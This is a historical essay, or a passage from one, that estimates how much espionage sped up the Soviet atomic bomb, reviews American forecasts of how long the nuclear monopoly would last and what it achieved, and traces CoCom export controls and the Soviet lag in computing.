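The early reports had little effect. Beria suspected that the British spies were feeding him disinformation. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), an article on Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer who recalls that Beria thought the enemy wanted to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on work "which had no future". In any case, a weapon three years away could not help defend Moscow in 1941.

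Kurchatov first saw the MAUD report in late 1942 and judged that good physicists had written it and that a bomb was more feasible than his colleagues had thought. In the first half of 1943 he received detailed information on plutonium, which became the preferred route to a bomb. Plutonium was attractive because it is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two, whereas uranium-235 and ordinary uranium are almost identical chemically.

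The reports from Los Alamos then led him to turn away from the plutonium gun. The Americans had already had to abandon that design because of stray neutrons from spontaneous fission, in which atoms split on their own. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so the problem was new to them.

Kurchatov also knew from intelligence that a running reactor produces xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down. His production reactor had enough margin to keep running.

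Intelligence had both benefits and drawbacks for Soviet uranium enrichment. Soviet scientists had favoured centrifuges, which separate out the lighter uranium-235 by spinning uranium as a gas. They switched to gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through thousands of fine filters, because they knew it worked in America and had blueprints of the plant. According to Oleynikov, when the Soviet plant started in 1948, uranium stuck to the pipes, engineers had to replace nearly 5,000 leaky compressors, and even after two passes the product was only 75 per cent uranium-235 instead of the planned 90. The Soviet Union got no highly enriched uranium until 1951. It later returned to centrifuges, so the blueprints may have led it to a workable but inferior method.

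Kurchatov and Khariton decided to copy the American implosion design for the bomb. Khariton told Holloway that they were under pressure to build it quickly. The Soviet bomb was probably not an exact copy, since reproducing every part would have been harder than adapting the design.

Kurchatov wrote that espionage let the project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases," but his staff still had to repeat much of the work. He could not tell most of them where his information came from, so he presented it in meetings as his own suggestions, which they then tested. Some assumed another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

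There were good technical reasons to repeat the work as well. The designers had to measure how fast their own explosives detonated and how their own metals behaved under pressure, because figures from Los Alamos held only for materials made to the same standard. They also had personal reasons. A story later circulated in the project that Beria had a list of who would be shot and who would be imprisoned if the first test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

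Kurchatov's secrecy makes the veterans poor witnesses to the effect of espionage. Several speakers at the reunion insisted that they had worked without foreign intelligence, but Reed and Kramish ask how they could have known.

The hydrogen bomb allows a rare comparison between Soviet work done with and without stolen material, though it is only one case. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept for such a bomb, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study how one might work. Zeldovich's group saw Fuchs's material, but Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Tamm's group produced the first working Soviet device, tested in August 1953. It used Sakharov's alternative design, in which layers of fissile material alternate with fusion fuel. The Americans eventually gave up on the concept Fuchs had described.

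### The Soviet effort at home

The Soviet Union could use the physics it stole because its own scientists understood it. Kurchatov, Khariton and Zeldovich all came from Leningrad institutes that had studied chain reactions before the war, and Khariton had taken his doctorate at Cambridge.

The project also had priority for labour. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 showing that more than 600,000 people worked on it. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants. In 1950, the CIA had estimated a total of up to 460,000.

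Some 45,000 workers built the reactor at Mayak, the plutonium complex in the southern Urals, in a pit 40 metres deep. Thousands of prisoners dug the pit and laid out the surrounding infrastructure. When their terms ended, the authorities gave them new sentences and sent them to Siberia so that they could not talk. Some former prisoners still got out of the country and told Western intelligence what they had seen.

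The hardest stage came after the reactor started. Chemists had to dissolve the irradiated fuel and extract a very small amount of plutonium from it. Their process should have purified the plutonium by a factor of a million, but in practice the factor was only 860. They had to redevelop the whole process with university laboratory equipment. The plant received its first fuel on 22 December 1948. By the end of March it had yielded 8.7 grams of metal, and by the end of June there was enough plutonium for a bomb.

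The project saved time by ignoring safety. Liya Sokhina, then a young chemist at Mayak, swept plutonium oxide from the rafters after a fire, without a mask or gloves. In 1949 more than 30 per cent of the people in the separation plant received 100 to 400 rads of radiation. When Reed and Kramish wrote, the acceptable limit in the United States was 5 rads a year. The process was also wasteful, and only 40 per cent of the plutonium metal survived being shaped into parts.

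By 1955 the government had awarded the title Hero of the Soviet Union to 29 people in the project, the great majority of them from the plants that produced the materials. Stalin's officials apparently thought the project had succeeded mainly because of the work at these plants.

### The German scientists

German specialists also helped with materials. Some went to the Soviet Union willingly in 1945, some had little choice, and soldiers deported others in October 1946. The inventor Manfred von Ardenne recalled Beria telling him to build the atomic bomb. Ardenne feared he would never get home if he did, so he offered to work on enrichment and leave the bomb to the Russians.

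According to Oleynikov, the main German contribution was in uranium processing and enrichment. Nikolaus Riehl, who had been chief scientist of the Auer company, helped set up a plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, to turn uranium into metal for the reactors. His team replaced its slow purification method with one that used ether, which was ready by June 1946, six months before the first Soviet chain reaction. Riehl had learned of the method from the Russian translation of the Smyth Report rather than from espionage. In 1949 the government named him a Hero of Socialist Labour, the only German to receive that honour.

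The Germans who worked on enrichment were too late to affect the first bomb. Peter Thiessen and Reinhold Reichmann developed better filters for the diffusion plants, and Gustav Hertz and Heinz Barwich worked out how to keep the flow of gas stable. Their work contributed to a bomb with uranium parts that the Soviets tested in 1951. Other German groups worked on heavy water and on a new type of reactor, neither of which the first bomb needed.

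German equipment was useful throughout the Soviet project. For nearly five years after the war, almost all of its electronic components came from Germany, and the control board at the test site had two hundred relays from a factory that had made V-2 missiles.

Oleynikov concludes that German resources, including uranium, equipment and people, saved the Soviet project "up to five years". This figure does not measure what the spies achieved. It also seems too high, because it appears to assume that without German help the Soviets would have needed about the ten years that American intelligence expected. That forecast did not allow for how quickly the Soviets found their own ore.

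### Did espionage save one to two years?

OSTI says espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. It cites Holloway's book and a history by Christopher Andrew and Vasili Mitrokhin, so the estimate is not independent of Holloway.

Carnegie Quarterly reports from the book that, on "the best estimates", the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. Counting from August 1949, that means intelligence saved 16 to 40 months, which is longer than the usual claim. The article does not say who made these estimates or how. Holloway was more cautious in his 2018 interview, saying only that the Soviet physicists would have gone more slowly.

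Other sources give similar figures with even less support. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Fuchs and Hall saved the Soviet Union "probably a year to two years". An article on Libmonster, a Russian online archive, puts the gain at a year at most and attributes this estimate to "many competent scientists", whom it does not name.

Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, reject the idea that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists produced the first bomb. They thought some former intelligence officers had exaggerated their role. According to a companion piece, *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), they also pointed to Soviet physicists' work before 1941. As the bomb's chief designer, Khariton had a reputation to protect. But Barkovsky, who had the opposite interest, largely agreed with him. He thought intelligence had saved time, but told the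 reunion that Soviet scientists had solved the scientific problems.

That is mainly a dispute over credit. Able physicists could have built the bomb without help and still have finished a year later.

### The Soviet design of 1951

The Soviets tested a bomb of their own design on 24 September 1951, which provides one check on these estimates. The scientists had disliked having to copy the American bomb, and once the copy worked they pressed on with a better one. The new bomb yielded 40 kilotons, twice as much as the first, with half the diameter, two-thirds of the weight and much less fissile material.

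If the 1951 bomb was the earliest the Soviets could have built without American drawings, espionage saved them almost 25 months. But that bomb was far more ambitious than a first bomb had to be. Without the drawings, and under pressure from Stalin, Soviet scientists would probably have built a cruder bomb sooner, which would make 25 months an overestimate.

The estimate could also be too low. By 1951 the Soviet designers had built and tested a bomb of the American design, and had learned from it how implosion behaves and how to shape plutonium. Without that experience, their own design might have taken longer.

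The comparison also provides no information about the plutonium supply, since the plants were already running by 1951. Making bombs in quantity took even longer. In March 1949 Stalin approved a factory to make 20 bombs a year, but it was not finished until December 1951, when Khariton accepted its first three. These were copies of the American design, which was obsolete by then.

### What the project was waiting for

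The last weeks before the 1949 test suggest that the Soviet team was waiting for plutonium, and that finishing the design a year earlier would not have brought the test forward. Plutonium deliveries continued into August, the team began trial assemblies on August 18, and the bomb exploded 11 days later.

A comparison with Los Alamos suggests that the stolen design saved the Soviet Union a lot of work but no time. Los Alamos took 27 months from April 1943 to its first test. The Soviet weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946, so at the same pace it would have had its own design in the summer of 1948, a year before there was enough plutonium for a bomb.

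But this treats the design and the plutonium as separate strands, and they were not. Los Alamos discovered that a plutonium gun would not work only when it had reactor plutonium to measure. Without Fuchs, the Soviets might have worked on a gun until they had samples of their own. If they had found the problem in February 1949, soon after the first fuel reached the chemists, the outcome would depend on how long they then took to develop implosion:

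| Without the stolen design | Bomb ready | Later than August 1949 by |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet designers work on implosion from the start | When the plutonium is | No delay |
| They switch in February 1949 and take 12 months, as Los Alamos did | February 1950 | 6 months |
| They switch in February 1949 and take 24 months | February 1951 | 18 months |

Los Alamos had already done some work on implosion when it abandoned the plutonium gun design, so 12 months may be too low an estimate for a team starting from nothing. But the Soviets might have anticipated the problem. Flerov had co-discovered spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, and the experimental reactor could have supplied tiny samples of plutonium from 1947.

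Stolen information could also have sped up plutonium production. The 1943 reports on plutonium probably did not save much time, because the Smyth Report made the same route public in August 1945, before the crash programme had properly begun. Until then, Kurchatov had too few people to make much use of the reports. The warning about xenon was more useful, because a reactor built without enough margin for it would have stalled, and enlarging the reactor might have taken months. The chemistry was the slowest part of the work, and the spies could offer little help with it.

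Espionage may have saved the Soviet Union a few months on the reactor and up to 18 months on the design, so the total saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two years. Around a year seems most likely, which is at the lower end of the usual claim. If the Americans had kept the design and the reactor problems secret, their monopoly might have lasted about five years instead of four.

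## How long the atomic monopoly was expected to last, and what it was used for

In 1945 American leaders did not know their atomic monopoly would last four years. Guesses ranged from two years to forever. These guesses affected policy, because a government that expected a twenty-year monopoly could keep a small army, but might want to settle matters with Moscow quickly if it expected only two or three years.

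Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of the forecasts. Each error in the table is the time from the predicted date to the Soviet test of 29 August 1949.

| Date | Forecaster | Access to secrets | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Leslie Groves, to the War Department | Almost complete | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 3 to 6 years too late |
| October 1945 | Groves, to the House of Representatives | Almost complete | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 years too late |
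| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, a physicist on the wartime project | Partial | 6 years | 2 years too late |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | Almost complete | 15 to 20 years, probably nearer 20 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| December 1945 | Senator Arthur Vandenberg | Little | Perhaps 2 years | Almost 2 years too early |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | High for Bethe | 5 years | About 2 years too late |
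| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, wartime head of the Chicago reactor laboratory | High | At least 4 years, possibly not before 1970 | About 3 to 20 years too late |
| September 1948 | CIA | Partial | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 10 months to almost 4 years too late |
| November 1948 | William Laurence, a journalist who had covered the project from inside | Some | About 4 years | Over 3 years too late |

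Gordin finds that people with more secret information tended to expect the atomic monopoly to last longer, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate. Groves was counting on the Combined Development Trust's control of uranium, but he couldn't mention it in public, so he talked about the backwardness of Soviet industry. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and thought them just as able.

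The pattern is loose, though. Bethe had worked at Los Alamos and still guessed five years. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", which he later called a bad guess. With so few forecasters, it is hard to separate the effect of secrets from that of temperament or profession. Institutional interest also played a part. The new Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, preferred short forecasts, and the Navy preferred long ones.

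Groves also told the House that where the time fell within his range of 5 to 20 years depended entirely on how "all-out" the other country's effort was and how far it "threw security to the winds". The Soviet effort was about as all-out as possible, so his estimate for that case was five years, which was only 14 months too long and closer than Szilard's estimate. Groves was mainly wrong about which end of his range would apply. According to Gordin, hardly anyone allowed for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice the rest of the economy to the bomb. He also says that the obstacles Groves named were real, and that the uranium shortage and damaged heavy industry slowed the project more than the physics did. The physicists' estimate was better partly because Stalin overrode difficulties they had underrated.

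### Five years from when, and until what?

Gordin also notes that people kept repeating the forecast of "five years" as time passed. That forecast was one year too long in August 1945 but four years too long in August 1948. He reads the CIA's dates of 1950 and 1953 as five years from the first bombs and five years from the time of writing.

The CIA's record fits that reading only in part. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast of a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 to an estimate from October 1946, when 1953 was seven years away. Over the next three years, analysts barely changed those dates but increasingly favored the later one. They repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

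Forecasters also rarely explained which event they were forecasting. In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin lists some possibilities, including a first test, a bomb that an aircraft can carry and a stockpile. Whose forecast was right can depend on which event is chosen. Time's *World War III Preview*, a report on Bethe and Seitz's article, describes their prediction that almost any industrial nation could "start producing bombs" in about five years, and the October 1946 estimate referred to "the stage of production". The Soviets finished their factory for making bombs in series in December 1951. If both forecasts referred to the completion of such a factory, both were correct.

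The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, forecast that the Soviet Union would complete a first bomb. It also predicted that the Soviets would have at most 50 bombs in 1955, even if they completed the first in 1950. By CNDP's estimates, they passed 100 in 1953.

### What the analysts had to go on

The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union, so its analysts relied on the American timetable. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that stage to a bomb, so the analysts called January 1950 the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet one.

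The rule was accurate, since the Soviets took almost exactly as long. But they had reached that stage in December 1946, so the rule would have given July 1949, one month before the actual test. The analysts were wrong mainly about the starting point, and they also treated the result as a worst case when it was close to the truth.

The analysts had a clue that the Soviet project was further along than they thought. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity is used to make uranium metal. According to Steury, the analysts calculated that the shipments could yield up to 60 tons of uranium a month, which suggested two plutonium reactors. But pre-war geological surveys indicated that the Soviets did not have enough ore for such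 a project. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly.

They also discounted espionage, and as late as 1950 they believed it had not helped the Soviets. Groves had less reason to overlook it, because in April 1945 he told the Secretary of War that Soviet espionage groups had been seeking details of the project since early 1943 (Groves 1945, *Atomic Fission Bombs*). Yet he seems to have left espionage out of his forecasts.

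### How many bombs the United States had

In the same memorandum, Groves wrote that if the United States kept its lead, its future would be "much safer" and the chances of world peace greatly increased. He also expected to have a plutonium bomb ready every ten days from late August 1945, or about 36 a year. After the war, production fell far below that rate, according to official figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, a fact sheet released with the data in 1993.

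| Year | Bombs in stockpile | Built that year | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |

These official counts are lower than CNDP's, which give 235 American warheads for 1949. They show the United States passing 100 warheads in 1949 and 1,000 in 1953, each a year later than in CNDP's figures. The American lead over the Soviet Union was therefore about four years at 100 warheads and about six at 1,000, instead of five and seven.

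For more than half of the monopoly, the United States had 13 bombs or fewer. It was also short of crews and aircraft. In 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and a large team needed two days to assemble each bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

In its most ambitious attempt to use the monopoly, the United States offered to give it up and place atomic energy under international control. In January 1946 the Secretary of State appointed a committee on international control, and its advisers produced the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It divided nuclear work into "safe" activities, which nations could carry out themselves, and "dangerous" ones, such as mining uranium and making bomb material, which an international Atomic Development Authority would own or run. *International Control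 of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that a simple ban was unattractive because the planners did not want to lose the benefits of nuclear technology.

Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would hand over its bombs only in stages, once controls were working.

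The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with states outlawing the bomb and destroying existing stocks before negotiating controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

Each side had a reasonable objection to the order of steps the other proposed. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their mines and stop their own project while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up their weapons with no way to check whether the Soviets were building some. A better draft probably would not have succeeded, since Stalin had already ordered a bomb at any cost and was unlikely to admit foreign inspectors. The long forecasts can't have helped either,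 because an official who believed Groves's estimate of twenty years had little reason to offer the Soviets better terms in 1946.

### Berlin and the dispute over leverage

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. In July 1948 Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain, but these aircraft had not been adapted to carry atomic bombs.

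Historians disagree about whether the bomb helped the United States during the Berlin blockade or at any other point in the monopoly. In 1965 Gar Alperovitz argued that American leaders had used it against Japan partly to make the Soviet Union more manageable in Europe. E-International Relations' *Strategic or Symbolic?* argues that they gained little. Stalin was hardly intimidated, gave up almost nothing in Eastern Europe and sped up his own programme. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the blockade itself challenged the only country with atomic bombs.

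Other evidence suggests that the monopoly restrained Stalin. He did not shoot down the transport aircraft during the Berlin blockade, and he ended the blockade without getting what he wanted. In his Carnegie Council talk, Gordin says that Stalin approved the North Korean invasion of 1950 after the first Soviet atomic test, and that the test seems to have been a major motive, though he calls the evidence unclear without the North Korean archives. If the end of the monopoly freed Stalin to take that risk, the monopoly must have restrained him before. But American troops had left South Korea in 1949 and the Communists had won in China, and either event might have been enough to change his mind.

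The disagreement is about what Stalin would have done if the United States had not had the bomb. He may never have intended to attack Western Europe. CIA analysts at the time thought an attack unlikely, and Steury writes that later research has vindicated them. If Stalin had no such plans, the bomb did not prevent an invasion, but it did give Western governments the confidence to keep smaller armies, which saved them a great deal of money. The evidence that the monopoly achieved more than this is weak. It may have made Stalin more careful about starting a war, but it did not make him give up territory he already held.

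The Soviets could also weaken the threat by bluffing. In November 1947 Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, announced that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin thinks such claims were partly meant to deter an American attack.

### Why the United States did not attack first

A country that expects to lose its monopoly has a reason to fight before that happens. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. An article by Gentile, held by DTIC, describes the idea of preventive war as widespread among American planners. They were often cryptic about it because the idea went against a strong American belief that the country should never strike first.

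There were practical objections as well. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee concluded that even a successful attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent and would not by itself bring surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

American officials considered preventive war again after the Soviet test. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the State Department official Paul Nitze, says he led the drafting of NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, between February and April 1950. Nitze thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn, but NSC-68 still rejected preventive war. It argued that most Americans would find such a war unacceptable and that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet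 leadership give in. That August, the Secretary of the Navy publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech.

### Holding a lead and using it

The United States held its atomic monopoly for 49 months but could have used it for a much shorter time. The stockpile reached 50 bombs at some point in 1948, 8 to 20 months before the Soviet test. It passed 133, the number in the plan that Harmon's committee studied, only in 1949. If the attack required 133 bombs, the monopoly became usable at about the time it ended, and even then the committee doubted that the attack would work.

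Even with more bombs, the United States could have turned its lead into a lasting advantage only by making the Soviet Union stop its programme and then checking, perhaps for decades, that it had stopped. The Baruch Plan asked for this without a threat, and the Soviet Union refused. A preventive war would have tried to impose it by force, but no American government was willing to accept the consequences of such a war.

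Losing the monopoly also hurt the American position less in the short term than many had feared. In 1950 Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions. Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, and by 1953 the American stockpile had grown to 1,169 weapons, almost seven times its size when the monopoly ended.

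## Controlling exports through an alliance: CoCom, 1949–1994

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States and its allies still led the Soviet Union in most advanced industries. To protect that lead, they created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which restricted sales to communist countries until 1994. The United States could not do this alone, because a Soviet buyer turned away by an American firm could often go to a British or West German one.

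### How CoCom worked

CoCom was not based on a treaty, and in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubts that the members ever put their agreement in writing. The committee began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, joined by 1953. Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside but usually avoided sales that would cause a serious quarrel.

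West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, since governments would then have to defend the embargo in their parliaments. But as an informal committee it could not punish anyone, and each government issued its own export licences and prosecuted its own firms.

The members kept three lists. One covered weapons, another covered nuclear materials and reactors, and the third covered industrial goods with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines, machine tools and computers. Most disputes concerned the third list. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods on it without special permission. They could sell others up to a quota, and the least sensitive ones in any quantity as long as they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

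Suppose a French firm wanted to sell Poland a computer on the embargo list. It would ask the French government for an exception, and the government would raise the case at CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could block the sale. The rules gave members 18 days to decide, but the Americans often took much longer because several departments in Washington had to review each case. France could still go ahead by declaring that its national interest required the sale, though governments did this only about a dozen times in 30 years. They more often settled awkward cases privately, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

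The United States also controlled what happened to many of its products after export. A French firm that had bought a computer under an American licence needed another American licence to resell it. Some French officials suspected that Washington delayed these licences to help American competitors.

### American aid and the length of the list

In its early years CoCom depended on American aid. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade with Eastern Europe had grown to about $2.5 billion.

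In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but it never carried out the threat. The president could waive the penalty, and CoCom's approval of an exception gave him a reason to do so.

CoCom survived the loss of this leverage because members had come to find it useful. Japan, for example, could point to the list when China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell something it would rather not sell. But as American influence declined, the European members pushed for a shorter list. OTA gives these estimates of its length:

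| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

These counts are a crude measure of strictness, since one item might be a single metal and another a whole class of computers. But they show how much the members relaxed the embargo after the Korean War.

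In 1952, during the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee, or ChinCom, with a longer list of restricted goods than the one for the Soviet Union. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, a ChinaTalk article by Galeev and Sastry, describes ChinCom as a punishment for China's part in the war, whereas CoCom was meant for long-term competition with another superpower. The extra restrictions made little sense once the Soviet Union could buy the same goods and pass them on to China. Britain dropped them in 1957 and the other allies followed, though the United States kept its own embargo on China until the 1970s.

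The value of exceptions also grew, from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Computers made up 63 per cent of the 1977 total. Of the 1,087 requests that year, CoCom rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. American firms were nevertheless the largest source of requests, because they made many of the computers that communist countries wanted. Firms had little reason to apply for a sale they expected the committee to block, so the low refusal rate does not show that the controls were weak.

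### From products to know-how

In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel under Fred Bucy, an electronics executive, argued that the United States was paying too much attention to finished products. It wanted export controls to concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how and on "keystone" equipment, meaning machines needed to make other advanced products. A smuggled chip-making machine may help the buyer far more than a smuggled computer, because it can make chips for thousands of computers.

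The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), by a panel that advised the American government, gives the example of precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviet Union had bought legally. Britain had made a similar mistake after 1825 by allowing machine tools to be sold abroad.

Know-how was harder to control than goods because people could pass it on in a training course or a conversation. The new approach also didn't solve the old problem that other countries were learning to make the products. By 1990 a Soviet buyer could legally get personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea, and CoCom removed most personal computers from its list that year.

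CoCom ended mainly for political reasons. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and Western governments wanted Russia's economy to modernise. They closed the committee on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with Russia among its founding members. It keeps lists of weapons and dual-use goods but leaves licensing to each government. It has no named target, and no member can veto another's sale. Members mainly exchange information about what they have sold or refused to sell.

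### How far behind Soviet computers were

Computing is the best case for studying what CoCom achieved, because it was a major concern of the committee and the dates of many machines are known. Most of the dates below come from Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). The IBM 370 date is the one usually given, and the Soviet date beside it is Goodman's forecast.

| Milestone | West | Soviet Union | Lead time |
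|---|---|---|---|
| First working stored-program computer | 1949 (EDSAC, Britain) | 1951 (MESM) | 2 years |
| Large transistor computer | 1958 (Philco S-2000) | 1964 (M-220) | 6 years |
| Successful use of integrated circuits in a medium or large computer | 1965 (RCA Spectra 70/45) | 1972–1973 | 7 to 8 years |
| IBM 360, or a machine that could run its programs, in regular production | 1965 | 1972–1973 (Ryad) | 7 to 8 years |
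| The same for the IBM 370 | 1971 | 1979–1982 (Ryad-2) | 8 to 11 years |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, and the Soviet Union had smaller transistor machines before the M-220. But the lead time clearly grew during the 1950s and 1960s.

The Soviet Union started well in computing. It tried to buy ENIAC, the first large American electronic computer, and when that failed, its engineers built their own machines, including MESM, the first stored-program computer in continental Europe. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production.

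The Soviet Union fell much further behind in the number of machines it built. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series computers between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and M-220 combined over about 15 years. Many Soviet computers also lacked adequate memory, printers and magnetic storage, so they were of little use for keeping accounts or tracking supplies.

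### The decision to copy IBM

The IBM 360, produced from 1964–1965, was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, so customers could move to a larger model without rewriting their software. The Soviet Union's first attempt at such a family, the Ural-10 series, was hard to program and badly suited to office work, and Soviet factories probably made no more than 1,000.

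In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to rely on foreign computer designs. In her history master's thesis, *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello (2010) calls this the "make-or-take" decision, borrowing the phrase from the historian Anne Fitzpatrick. The new computer family was called Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". Moscow announced it that December as a Soviet project, then pressed its East European allies to join. A CIA report dates the final choice of the IBM pattern to about 1969, though work on some models had apparently begun earlier.

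The choice was controversial. Some officials wanted a design from within the bloc out of national pride. Poland preferred to continue with a line based on British computers, and Romania favored French designs. East Germany, which was already copying the 360, argued for it. The strongest argument was that a machine that followed IBM's design could run software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars.

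Time reported that the project began when Soviet agents evidently took an IBM 360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s. That may be true, but the engineers could get much of what they needed without stealing it. Several East European countries had legally bought small and medium-sized 360s, along with the software. IBM also had thousands of customers around the world, and Goodman thinks there was no effective way to keep the programs or their manuals secret.

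Ryad was a functional copy of the IBM machines. It used the same instructions and could exchange tapes and disks with them to some extent, but its circuits and components were different. Goodman notes that nobody had ever reproduced a major computer system part for part.

The first Ryad prototypes appeared in 1971, and within two months they went back to the Minsk factory for redesign. Two of the seven planned models were in serious technical trouble in 1973, and the largest did not go into production until 1977. But Ryad was still a great improvement for Soviet users. Earlier tape had been so unreliable that users constantly had to make spare copies, and some card readers had crushed the cards.

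### What copying cost

Copying reduced the risk of choosing a bad design, but it guaranteed that Soviet computers would stay behind:

Lag = time before the copier chooses a model + time to build the copy

For the IBM 360, the lag was about two years (1965 to 1967) plus five or six years (1967 to 1972 or 1973). A country copying a machine can shorten either part, but it can't eliminate the lag if it waits for the finished product. By the time Ryad was in production, IBM was already selling the 370, which the Soviet Union and its allies then decided to copy too.

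Cappiello thinks the decision was disastrous because it took people and money away from a field with some of the country's best scientists and made their progress depend on IBM's. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." It is hard to know how well the other path would have gone. The best Soviet design of the 1960s, the BESM-6, was ten times as fast as any other Soviet computer in series production until 1973. But it was far less powerful than the best American machine of its time, and factories built only just over 150 in 12 years.

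### Controls, planning or copying?

Copying can't explain how the gap opened, because Soviet computers were already six or seven years behind when the leadership chose to copy. Copying also doesn't always fail. RCA in the United States and several Japanese firms also built machines that followed IBM's design, and Goodman says the Japanese were the most successful. They had to compete for customers, which gave them a reason to improve on the original.

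Export controls don't explain the timing of the Soviet lag very well either. The embargo list was longest in 1952, when Soviet computers were about two years behind, and it was more than two-fifths shorter by 1965, when the lag was much longer. This comparison may understate the controls' effect, however. A good laboratory could build an early computer by hand, but later ones required large numbers of reliable transistors and circuits, so the lack of Western manufacturing equipment would have done more harm.

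Goodman mostly blames Soviet priorities and central planning. He believes the military could have had better computers in the early 1960s if it had pressed for them. Soviet travel restrictions kept specialists from learning from foreigners, and secrecy stopped knowledge from spreading at home. Factory managers had to meet quotas for the number of processors they made, so they neglected printers, disk drives and repairs. Replacing a broken part could take a year in the Soviet Union, while an American firm would do it within days.

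Some Soviet managers had reason to avoid computers, which could leave a record of the unofficial deals they often relied on to get supplies. At an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, a Ryad machine in a room without air conditioning ran for three hours a day instead of the expected 15.

Goodman says little about export controls, so he may underestimate them. His evidence on Eastern Europe suggests that isolation mattered. East Germany and Hungary also had planned economies and faced the same embargo, but he thinks their computing may have been better for their size than the Soviet Union's, perhaps because they had more contact with the West. Soviet isolation was partly self-imposed and partly the result of Western policy.

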